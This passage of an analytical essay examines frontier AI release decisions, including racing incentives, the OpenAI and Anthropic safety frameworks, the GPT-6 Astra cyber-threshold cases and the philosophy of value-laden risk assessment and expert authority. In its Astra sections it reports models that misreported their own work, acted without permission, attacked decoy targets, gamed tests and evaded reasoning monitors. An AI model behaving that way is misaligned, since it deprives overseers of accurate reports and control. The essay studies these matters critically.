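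A more serious objection is that every company in a race can reason this way. Suppose two companies each have a model that would break the target by causing 1.5 incidents per 1,000 years. Each trusts its own work a little more than its competitor's, so it estimates that the other model would cause 2. Each also assumes that the other company will release regardless. With q at 0.8, each calculates that its own release would change the risk by 1.5 − (0.8 × 2) = −0.1 incidents per 1,000 years, a slight reduction, so both release. Each was right that the other would go ahead, but only because the other had made the same calculation. If both had held back, neither model would have caused an incident among the public.

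A release may also push competitors to cut their own tests short. If that added more than 1.1 incidents per 1,000 years, it would outweigh the gain the second adviser expected.

Governments use the same reasoning about each other. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

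### How OpenAI and Anthropic wrote rivals into their rules

OpenAI put a version of this argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. For ordinary releases too, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other developers' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and leadership again makes the final decision.

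Critics thought the clause encouraged companies to compete by loosening their safety standards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure, rather than safety, drove the company's decisions.

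OpenAI's conditions answer part of this criticism. The clause applies only after a rival has released something, so a guess about what a rival might do is not enough. If two companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, they could not take turns lowering their standards. But one careless developer could still lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. A stricter rule would let a company consider its rivals only when choosing among options that already meet the target. The second adviser could still recommend release under that rule, but the two companies with models at 1.5 could not release them.

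In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic argued that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals race. The new version of its policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The October 2024 version required the board's approval for changes to the policy.

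Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would carry on anyway and be less careful, but weaker if some are waiting to see whether anyone else will stop. Six months later, OpenAI slowed its own work first, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called "a bit of a script flip". OpenAI has since proposed common capability thresholds for all leading developers, partly so that cautious companies do not lose business to others, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Common thresholds would address the objection, because q matters much less if the rival has to meet the same standard.

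### Two decisions about Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, less than four weeks after saying it could not rule this out. It released the model two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) but restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra had built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. During one test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted decoy targets around very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6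 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Refusals alone would not justify that conclusion, since about one request in twelve got through. Other safeguards, including classifiers that check for signs of abuse and closer monitoring of high-risk users, are meant to catch what the refusals miss, but OpenAI's announcement gave no combined failure rate. The 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for Critical models and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified one, so OpenAI appears to have worked out the standard during the same weeks it was judging the model.

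OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions had drawbacks. Its monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Most people who repair software flaws would have to wait for the version most useful to them. Deciding how much disruption to accept meant weighing the attacks the restrictions might prevent against the repairs they might delay. OpenAI's tests provided evidence about the attacks, but its announcement included no estimate of the delayed repairs.

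OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next model. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted the interview and noted that Altman had said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business.

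Altman had a point, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. Safety and commercial interest therefore favoured the same decision, so the case gives little idea of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but its testers worried about. Mowshowitz thought the decision did put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it left Anthropic with the strongest model on the market. He urged Anthropic to respond by holding back its own next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. In terms of the example, OpenAI's restraint had made it safer for Anthropic to wait.

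In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not have made it. The next release supports his complaint. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, described behaviour similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

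The first of these faults resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, though it may have been much milder in GPT-6.2. OpenAI has not said what honesty score a model needs for release, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model improved and how much the company became more tolerant of the fault.

### Whether holding back makes people safer

A week after that release, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether some of their unreleased models could ever be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. The discussions were about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported another option, which was to offer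 limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems.

Their doubts were largely about measurement. Models that earn rewards for passing tests can learn to game the tests, and some of the most advanced ones had reportedly given misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, a good test result would no longer show that a model had met its target.

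The report is limited as evidence because its sources were anonymous, the accounts do not give the number who held each view, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out that neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

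*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The worry is that an AI system could seize power, either for its own ends or for a small group of people. A company would first use one model internally to help build a more capable successor. If the first model had bad aims, it could pass them on. By the time the company was considering whether to release the successor, the dangerous step would already have happened internally.

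Delaying release also widens the gap between the models a company has and the models everyone else knows about. Officials and the public have less warning of what is coming, outside researchers have weaker models to study, and only a few people can use the strongest systems. The author thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, instead of using it only internally from 24 February. For models that can do most AI research themselves, the author would even prefer public release before internal use.

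The author calls this view tentative, and the post includes many of the arguments against it. Holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger in the short run. The balance between the benefits and harms of release may differ between dangers. The author thinks that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model's refusals can limit them with less harm to defenders. A public release also lets other developers use the model for their own research or train their systems on its answers. The author thinks speeding up other developers in this way is plausibly the biggest drawback of release. A company or government that learns to delay releases may also find it easier to delay development later.

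The best choice depends on the danger. If a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, withholding it from the public removes most of the risk, unless someone steals it. If the model itself is untrustworthy, withholding it protects customers but not the company or anyone the model can reach over the internet. OpenAI, for example, kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but hoped to continue training from the same underlying model. The argument against delay is strongest if AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors. If that is many years away, delaying a release by a few months does much less harm.

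### Whether a safe model is good for people

A model might meet its target, stay under control and still leave people worse off. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A system that obeys its user, for instance, will help a user who wants to build dangerous AI. Critch concludes that researchers cannot tell whether their work will help humanity without a "social model", an account of how individuals, businesses and governments will use that work.

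Heron could pass every test and still do harm if one drug company bought exclusive access and used it to drive out competitors. It could also do far more good in a country with strong public laboratories than in one without them. The safety evaluations would give the same results in each case.

One reader objected that Critch's conclusion depends on which danger is greater. Someone who thinks AI with the wrong goals is a far bigger threat than AI that obeys the wrong people can reasonably work on obedience without knowing who will use the AI. This is a fair defence of the research but a less convincing defence of a release, because a company about to launch a product usually knows a good deal about its customers and can choose some of them.

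Critch wants technical staff to form social models of their own. That would make them better advisers, but not experts on drug markets or foreign governments, which other people study for a living. Safety researchers know most about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how far to trust the tests. They are also well placed to judge the dangers of internal use, which failures a company would notice after release, and which of those it could still correct. They can compare their own model with a rival's if they have access to both. They are much less trained to judge how many customers would switch, what patients lose by waiting, how a competitor's board or a foreign government will respond, and who will gain power from the product. Weighing these things against one another is a value judgement that knowing more about the model does not settle.

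Researchers can still give useful advice about a decision that depends on facts they do not know. In the example, they could report that the model meets the target, that the rival's model is four times as risky, and that release reduces the risk only if more than a quarter of users would otherwise switch to the rival's model. Someone who knows the customers could then estimate whether that many would switch.

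## Whether expert assessment can be kept free of value judgements

A researcher who reports that a rival's model is four times as risky, and leaves the decision to someone else, has still taken part in the decision if the figure contains a judgement about what matters. Since at least the time of the German sociologist Max Weber, in the early twentieth century, philosophers have argued about whether scientists can avoid such judgements. Most of their examples come from medicine, toxic chemicals and the climate, but the same dispute arises over a finding that OpenAI published about Astra in August 2026.

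### The argument for separation

The case for letting experts assess and others decide has three premises:

1. Experts know more than other people about the facts in their field.
2. Experts have no special authority over values, such as how many deaths a society should risk for the sake of a new medicine.
3. Assessing a risk requires facts and no values.

Experts should therefore assess risks, and other people should decide what to do about them. If assessment required value judgements, experts would be imposing their own values on everyone who relied on the result.

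Philosophers call the norm behind this argument the value-free ideal. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, defines it as the principle that scientists should not base the justification of their findings on moral or political values. He derives it from democracy, since elected institutions rather than a handful of experts should choose a society's goals, and from personal autonomy, since people cannot make their own choices if the findings they rely on already contain someone else's morality. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a more modest version, in which scientists should avoid such value judgements "as much as possible".

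The ideal of value-free science still allows many value judgements. Scientists may study biological weapons rather than spam because the weapons are worse, and they may refuse to run an experiment that would hurt people. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the American philosopher Rudner (1953) thought such choices made a weak objection to the ideal, because its defenders could reply that scientists make them before the research begins. He thought pointing to scientists' biases added little, since defenders agreed that scientists are biased and told them to try harder. Rudner wanted to show that scientists need values to do the science itself.

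### How American regulators divided the work

The US Environmental Protection Agency's handling of formaldehyde in the early 1980s is a good example for critics of political interference. Agency staff had prepared a recommendation on the chemical, which causes cancer in rats, when the Reagan administration took office. According to Mayo (1988), in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, newly appointed officials reassessed the data instead of signing the recommendation. They erased the highest risk estimates and gave less weight to the rat studies that had found cancer and more to the human studies that had not.

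Formaldehyde was one of several disputed cases, along with saccharin and asbestos. Congress had ordered a study of how agencies assess such risks. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book, divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter, then combine the answers into a description of the risk. Managers decide what to do, weighing health against the other effects of regulation.

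In its *Recommendations* chapter, the committee told agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding how to regulate them. People may stop trusting an assessment if they suspect, even wrongly, that the cost of a regulation affected how officials read the science.

However, the committee concluded that risk assessment requires more than facts and could not be completely free of policy, because assessors have to make assumptions wherever the data run out. It wanted agencies to agree on uniform guidelines for these assumptions, explain the assumptions in a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and submit the assessment to outside scientists for review. Agencies would not have to follow the reviewers' advice.

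The committee also advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation. It surveyed agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced political influence. Assessors need to know which options managers are considering, and managers need to hear from assessors how uncertain the results are. The committee thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix.

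The EPA adopted the scheme, and its own history describes a 1984 framework that emphasised assessors' duty to explain the strengths and weaknesses of their work. Later committees loosened the sequence. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) added a second approach that was "less linear and more interactive". In 1996 another committee recommended involving affected members of the public from the start. In 2009 another proposed that agencies identify their options before commissioning an assessment, but it still wanted to protect assessors from pressure to reach the answer a manager preferred.

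### Rudner's objection

Rudner argued that values enter science when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had framed the question that way.

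He gave no formula, but a simple one follows from the usual rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose testers must declare whether a model has a dangerous ability, and the probability that it does is p. Let M be the cost of missing a real danger and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that a correct answer costs nothing. Declaring the danger absent has an expected cost of p × M, and declaring it present has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The testers should therefore declare it present when

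p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a missed danger (M) | Cut-off | Finding when p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | Present |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Absent |

Two testers can agree on the evidence, both put the probability at 5%, and still publish opposite findings because they disagree about how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. Another week of testing might change their probability estimate without narrowing that disagreement. Someone who reads only "present" or "absent" cannot tell whether the tester found a lot of evidence or was very worried about missing something.

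The cut-off depends only on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If it is a million times worse, the cut-off is a probability of about one in a million, and no realistic number of tests could justify calling the danger "absent". This is a practical problem for AI because some researchers think the worst outcomes would be at least that bad.

### Reporting a probability instead

If the trouble comes from having to say "present" or "absent", scientists could report the probability of a hypothesis instead and let other people act on it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956). His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to pet monkeys. If the chance of live virus were 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the doctor would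 probably throw the batch away, while the vet might reasonably use it.

The doctor has more at stake than the vet, so a scientist who declared the vaccine safe would give the doctor the wrong answer, while declaring it unsafe would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey considered always applying the strictest standard, but this would give the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports a risk of 1 in 1,000, the doctor and the vet can each use their own values to decide whether the vaccine is safe enough.

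Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he listed Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account needed a satisfactory theory of probability and looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how likely they are to be true.

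Jeffrey seems right about private beliefs. A person can be fairly confident that the ice on a lake will hold without first accepting a theory about how confident they are. An adviser is in a different position because they have to stop collecting evidence at some point, choose a method and publish a figure that others will rely on. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists in this position, partly on the grounds that private and public decisions differ.

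Reporting a probability still reduces the problem. If testers publish 5% when a better analysis would have given 6%, few decisions will change, whereas a change from "absent" to "present" could stop a release. Testers can also publish a range. Rudner's answer therefore shows that some judgement remains, but not that it matters as much as before.

### Choices made before there is a result

A decision-maker who receives a probability can't correct for choices testers made while producing it, and may not know about them. This point is central to the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She examined research into whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer, and found that scientists had to weigh errors at several stages.

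Statistical tests are the most familiar case. Researchers who compare dosed rats with undosed ones must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, so regulators are less likely to impose needless costs on industry and more likely to allow too much pollution. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

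Researchers also had to decide how to classify what they saw. In 1978 scientists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. A pathologist re-examined slides of the female rats' livers for the EPA in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different numbers of tumours from the same slides. The seven pathologists had new standards intended to make classification clearer, but they still could not agree on some of the abnormalities and settled the matter by majority vote. The new count led the state of Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

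A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but may miss some cancers, and counting them all as cancer has the opposite effect. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally spread these errors evenly between the groups. It could not fully do so here because the pathologists could recognise the high-dose rats by their visibly damaged livers, and most of the borderline cases came from those rats.

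The scientists then disagreed about what the count meant. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than undosed rats, which might indicate that small amounts are safe. But the study had only about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an increase in cancer of one rat in a hundred. Some scientists assumed that every poison has a safe dose. Others compared dioxin to radiation, where even a tiny dose carries some risk.

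People who test AI models for hacking ability face similar choices. They have to decide how many days to spend improving a model's tools before concluding that the model can't break into a system, whether a break-in counts if a person fixed one step, and whether success on a practice network would carry over to a well-defended bank. A cautious tester and a relaxed one could make these choices honestly and report quite different probabilities.

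Douglas distinguished between direct and indirect roles for values, and her distinction does not allow scientists to find whatever they want. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when scientists reject an experiment because it would hurt people. This is acceptable when they choose which experiments to run, but not when they read the results, where they would be seeing a healthy liver because they wanted to see one. In an indirect role, a value helps to decide how much evidence is enough, given what an error would lead to. Erasing the high estimates for formaldehyde would not be justified under this distinction if the EPA's new officials did it because they disliked regulation.

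She applied the argument to the regulatory scheme in *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, which concludes that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free and that the process must change to accommodate this. Brian MacGillivray rejected the argument as applied to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, accepted that his criticisms worked against some versions of it but replied that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle.

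### Betz's defence of hedged reporting

Betz agreed that scientists who must give a plain answer under uncertainty have to decide which errors to risk, but he denied that they must give one. The pathologists could have reported a range of tumour counts, and the researchers could have shown how the risk changed under each theory of small doses. Scientists can also leave the choice of error rate to the reader by making a conditional statement, such as "if you accept this rate of false alarms, we find an effect".

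Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require scientists to give a probability. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that summarises climate research for governments. Its guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from barely understanding a process to being able to state a full probability distribution for it. At the lowest level, scientists may report that the process is poorly understood. Those who know only the order of magnitude should not give a precise figure.

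Douglas objected that scientists can also be wrong about how uncertain they are, and must decide whether that error matters. Betz answered that they can keep weakening a statement until it is as well established as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Such a statement could still be wrong in principle, but decision-makers don't need to worry about that.

Statements weak enough to avoid value judgements may not be very useful, though. "Heron might help someone make a biological weapon" is surely true, but it barely helps the chief executive decide whether to pay for another 300 staged attacks. Betz points out that a bare possibility can still guide policy, for example when a government plans for the worst case. That works if the precaution is cheap, but if it is expensive, the chief executive will ask how likely the worst case is. The testers will then have to give a figure that rests on the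 choices Douglas described, or leave someone who knows less to guess.

Hedging every choice also takes time. With ten uncertain choices and two reasonable options for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and testers with three days before a release will have to decide which are worth running. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and he treats value-free science as an ideal to approach. Hudson finds problems with this kind of hedging, but also argues that the case against value-free science itself depends on some value-free judgements. Douglas's argument seems to illustrate his point, because she has to treat it as a fact that a stricter statistical standard misses more real effects.

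### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal. The announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), combined several kinds of claim:

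| Part of the announcement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Tests over the previous few days indicated significant advances in coding and hacking | Evidence |
| Expert assessments contributed to the conclusion | Evidence, including the experts' own judgement |
| The definition of Critical | Capability threshold, which OpenAI chose earlier |
| The evidence does not rule out that Astra is Critical | Judgement about how much evidence is enough |
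| OpenAI will act before it knows whether Astra is Critical | Policy about errors |
| OpenAI will pause internal work with Astra that does not yet meet stricter security requirements | Decision |

The statement that OpenAI could not rule something out looks like one of Betz's hedged findings, which include a very similar phrase. But no company could ever completely rule out that a model has an ability its testers failed to find. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, so it must have thought that the evidence ruled out Critical well enough. "Cannot rule out" therefore seems to mean that the probability was above some cut-off. OpenAI stated neither the probability nor the cut-off. If the cut-off was 1%, the company was treating a missed danger as 99 times worse than a false alarm, and if it was 10%, as nine times worse.

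OpenAI had set out this policy in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, before applying it to Astra. It wrote there that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence", and gave this as an example of a safety margin. The same passage explains that some tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score does not prove that it has crossed one. Astra's high scores alone therefore could not have supported a much stronger statement than the one OpenAI made.

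Readers can tell from the published policy which error OpenAI prefers, but not by how much. The policy describes what the company has done "out of an abundance of caution" but does not commit it to do the same again. The final finding is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so another committee could follow the document faithfully and reach a different conclusion about Astra.

Jeffrey's problem with the vaccine also applies here, because OpenAI used one finding to justify several precautions with different downsides. Suppose Astra had a 5% chance of being Critical, and missing this would mean a loss of 99 units. If monitoring everything Astra did would lose 1 unit when the alarm was false, it would be justified at any probability above 1%. Stopping all work on Astra might lose 20 units, which raises the cut-off to about 17%. A 5% chance would then justify monitoring but not a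 complete stop, even if both would prevent the same harm. OpenAI's actual measures were somewhere between these, since it paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements. If OpenAI had given a probability, readers could have judged each measure separately.

OpenAI decided a few weeks later that Astra had reached the threshold. That finding does not show that the policy was right. If OpenAI raised the alarm whenever there was a 5% probability that a model had reached the threshold, about 19 in 20 alarms would be false, but the policy could still be good if missed dangers did enough harm. Outsiders would need to see many such findings, including the false alarms, to judge where the company sets its cut-off.

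### How much of the separation survives

Some of what assessors do requires value judgements, but it does not follow that they should use their own values wherever they can. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values on what they accept, even if they cannot exclude it. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, discusses an argument by Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt that people who abandon the value-free ideal must explain what will happen to the purposes it served. In regulation, one of those purposes was to stop officials from rewriting a risk estimate because they disliked its consequences, and that danger remains.

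Keeping the tasks apart also prevents people from counting the same worry twice. Suppose testers believe there is a 3% chance that Heron has a dangerous ability, but report 6% because missing the danger would be terrible. The chief executive has set a cut-off of 5% for the same reason. Heron fails, although it would have passed if only one of them had allowed for the harm a mistake could do. Testers should give their best estimate and leave the extra caution to the policy, where others can see it.

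A published error policy would meet most of Rudner's objection if it gave a cut-off for each precaution and the company also published its probability estimate. The finding would still depend on a value judgement, but the people who approved the policy would make that judgement, and the testers would only apply it. Anyone who thought the company too relaxed could use a lower cut-off and see whether the result changed. OpenAI's policy does not yet allow this. According to its framework, the company estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, so it may already have some of the figures.

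Publishing a cut-off does less to answer Douglas, because the probability still depends on choices the testers made earlier. The Red Book recommended agreeing on as many of these choices as possible in advance. An AI company could decide before testing how long testers should keep trying and how much human help disqualifies a success. Agreeing in advance has limits, since seven experts with common standards still had to vote on the rat livers.

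The remaining choices affect the result only in some cases, and testers can find out which. Suppose they estimate an 8% chance that Heron is dangerous if they count successes in which a person fixed one step, and 2% if they do not. Heron fails either way if the cut-off is 1% and passes either way if it is 10%. If the cut-off is 5%, the testers' choice decides the result, so they should report both figures and explain the choice to whoever set the cut-off instead of settling it among themselves.

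Even under a complete policy, OpenAI would choose the cut-off for everyone else. Most of the harm from a false alarm about Astra would fall on OpenAI and its customers, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on hospitals, banks and governments.

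## What philosophers have said about theorists and decision-makers

A company's researchers probably understand its model better than people at the hospitals and banks that the model could harm. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether knowing more gives anyone the right to choose for other people.

### Plato's philosopher-rulers and Kant's reply

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democratic city to a badly run ship. The owner is strong but slightly deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation, and they call the one person who has studied the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato's argument for giving power to philosophers has four premises:

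1. Governing is a skill, like navigation or medicine, and its purpose is the good of the people governed.
2. Nobody can govern well without knowing what is good.
3. Only a few people can acquire this knowledge, and only after long training.
4. Those who have a skill that other people's lives depend on should be the ones to use it.

Plato's future rulers would spend ten years studying mathematics, five studying philosophical argument and fifteen in junior public posts, so nobody would rule before the age of fifty. Rulers would own no private property. The philosopher Mary Warnock's Ditchley Foundation lecture, *Philosophy and Public Policy*, places Plato in an old tradition that expected philosophy to direct public policy. His argument would give the decision to release Heron to the people who tested it.

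Aristotle attacked the third premise. He pointed out that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a meal better than the cook. Similarly, a vaccine researcher knows things about Heron's value that its testers don't. But a householder may not discover that the wiring is dangerous until the house burns down. Plato's analogy is therefore most convincing for rare disasters, which users have no chance to learn from.

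Kant rejected the fourth premise. In 1796 he added a mock treaty clause to *Toward Perpetual Peace* requiring states armed for war to consult philosophers about the conditions for peace. The clause is secret because governments would find it humiliating to admit taking advice from their subjects. They can comply simply by letting philosophers speak freely in public. Kant argues in the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace* that philosophers should not become kings because possessing power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". According to *Reading the Secret Article in Toward Perpetual Peace* (2025), some scholars dismiss the clause because of its ironic tone, while others think it restates principles central to Kant's philosophy.

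Kant is concerned with the quality of the advice. If a researcher could block Heron's release, sales staff would lobby the researcher, who would also have past decisions to defend when reading the next set of results. Kant also thought that lawyers in state service apply the existing laws and do not ask whether the laws need improving. An employee who checks a model against the company's safety framework has a similar job, and somebody else has to be free to say the framework is bad.

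Kant also assumed that philosophers are "by nature incapable of plotting and lobbying", which is hard to believe of any profession. Many AI safety researchers own shares in the companies they advise, so keeping them out of power would not make them impartial. A stronger objection to Kant is that people who never face the consequences of a decision can become careless about it. An adviser who always recommends delay, and never has to explain it to a patient, may stop noticing the harm that delays cause.

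### Knowing the right decision and having the right to make it

The American political theorist Michael Walzer objected to rule by experts, even experts with perfect judgement. *Philosophy and Democracy* (Walzer, 1981) starts from Rousseau's idea that laws bind free people only if those people make them. He argues that citizens' claim to rule therefore depends on who they are rather than what they know, so they have a right to make wrong decisions, at least on some matters.

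Walzer imagines two buttons on his desk, one for policy A and one for policy B. He is sure that A is right, but that doesn't entitle him to press A, and if the citizens choose B, he should press B. Being right gives him a reason to argue for A and to hope that it wins. A philosopher can publish, campaign and intrigue like any other citizen, but has to accept the risk of losing.

He puts two limits on what the people may do. They may not single out individuals or groups for special treatment, and they may not give up their future right to decide or take it away from some fellow citizens. He resists also requiring them to choose what is right, because somebody would then need the power to overrule them.

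A defender of Plato could reply that it is never right to do wrong, so somebody should have the power to prevent it. Walzer answers that society would have to pick a group presumed to know better, and that the group's power would grow. His example is a right to welfare. Starving people can't take much part in politics, so judges who enforced such a right would seem to strengthen democracy. Walzer agrees that the right is defensible but thinks the judges would end up controlling much of the state's budget.

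This example is a serious problem for him because it shows that some outcomes are preconditions for democratic choice, and staying alive is another such precondition. His own limits on democratic choice may cover the most extreme AI cases, since citizens who cannot give up their future right to decide presumably cannot approve a model that is likely to end self-government. But they would still need to know how likely that is, and researchers disagree about it.

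Crooked Timber's *Walzer vs Philosophy* (2003) complained that Walzer habitually lets common-sense morality win over philosophy by default. That is a fair worry about who is right, but it doesn't address who decides, which is what the two buttons are about.

By Walzer's argument, neither researchers nor chief executives are entitled to make the release decision, because neither group is the people. Even a national vote might not be enough. Walzer writes that a people may redistribute its own income but not its neighbours', and the same presumably applies to risk. If so, American voters could not authorise a danger that falls mostly on other countries.

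The philosopher David Estlund reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument Estlund opposes, that political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that some people know them better than others. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) accepts both claims but denies that they give anyone authority to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

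Estlund thinks a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's expertise, and most people have never consented to their government. He therefore requires a justification for political power that every "qualified" point of view could accept. Racists and people who simply want to dominate others do not count as qualified, but people who are reasonably mistaken do. Even if the pope knew God's will, that would not entitle a government to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) applies this requirement to a proposal to give economists more votes. Estlund argues that the proposal fails because reasonable citizens could doubt that economists would use the extra votes well, even if that doubt is mistaken.

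Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe a related objection, that a group that does know more may have biases it is unaware of. Estlund does care about good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, and he thinks nobody can accept that, since people expect voting to give better results than chance.

Heron's customers resemble patients in that they agree to use it, but the people who might die in an attack have not agreed to anything. On Estlund's view, the company needs a justification those people could reasonably accept, and "our researchers know best" is not one. But a procedure that ignored the researchers would also be hard to justify, because it would lead to worse decisions.

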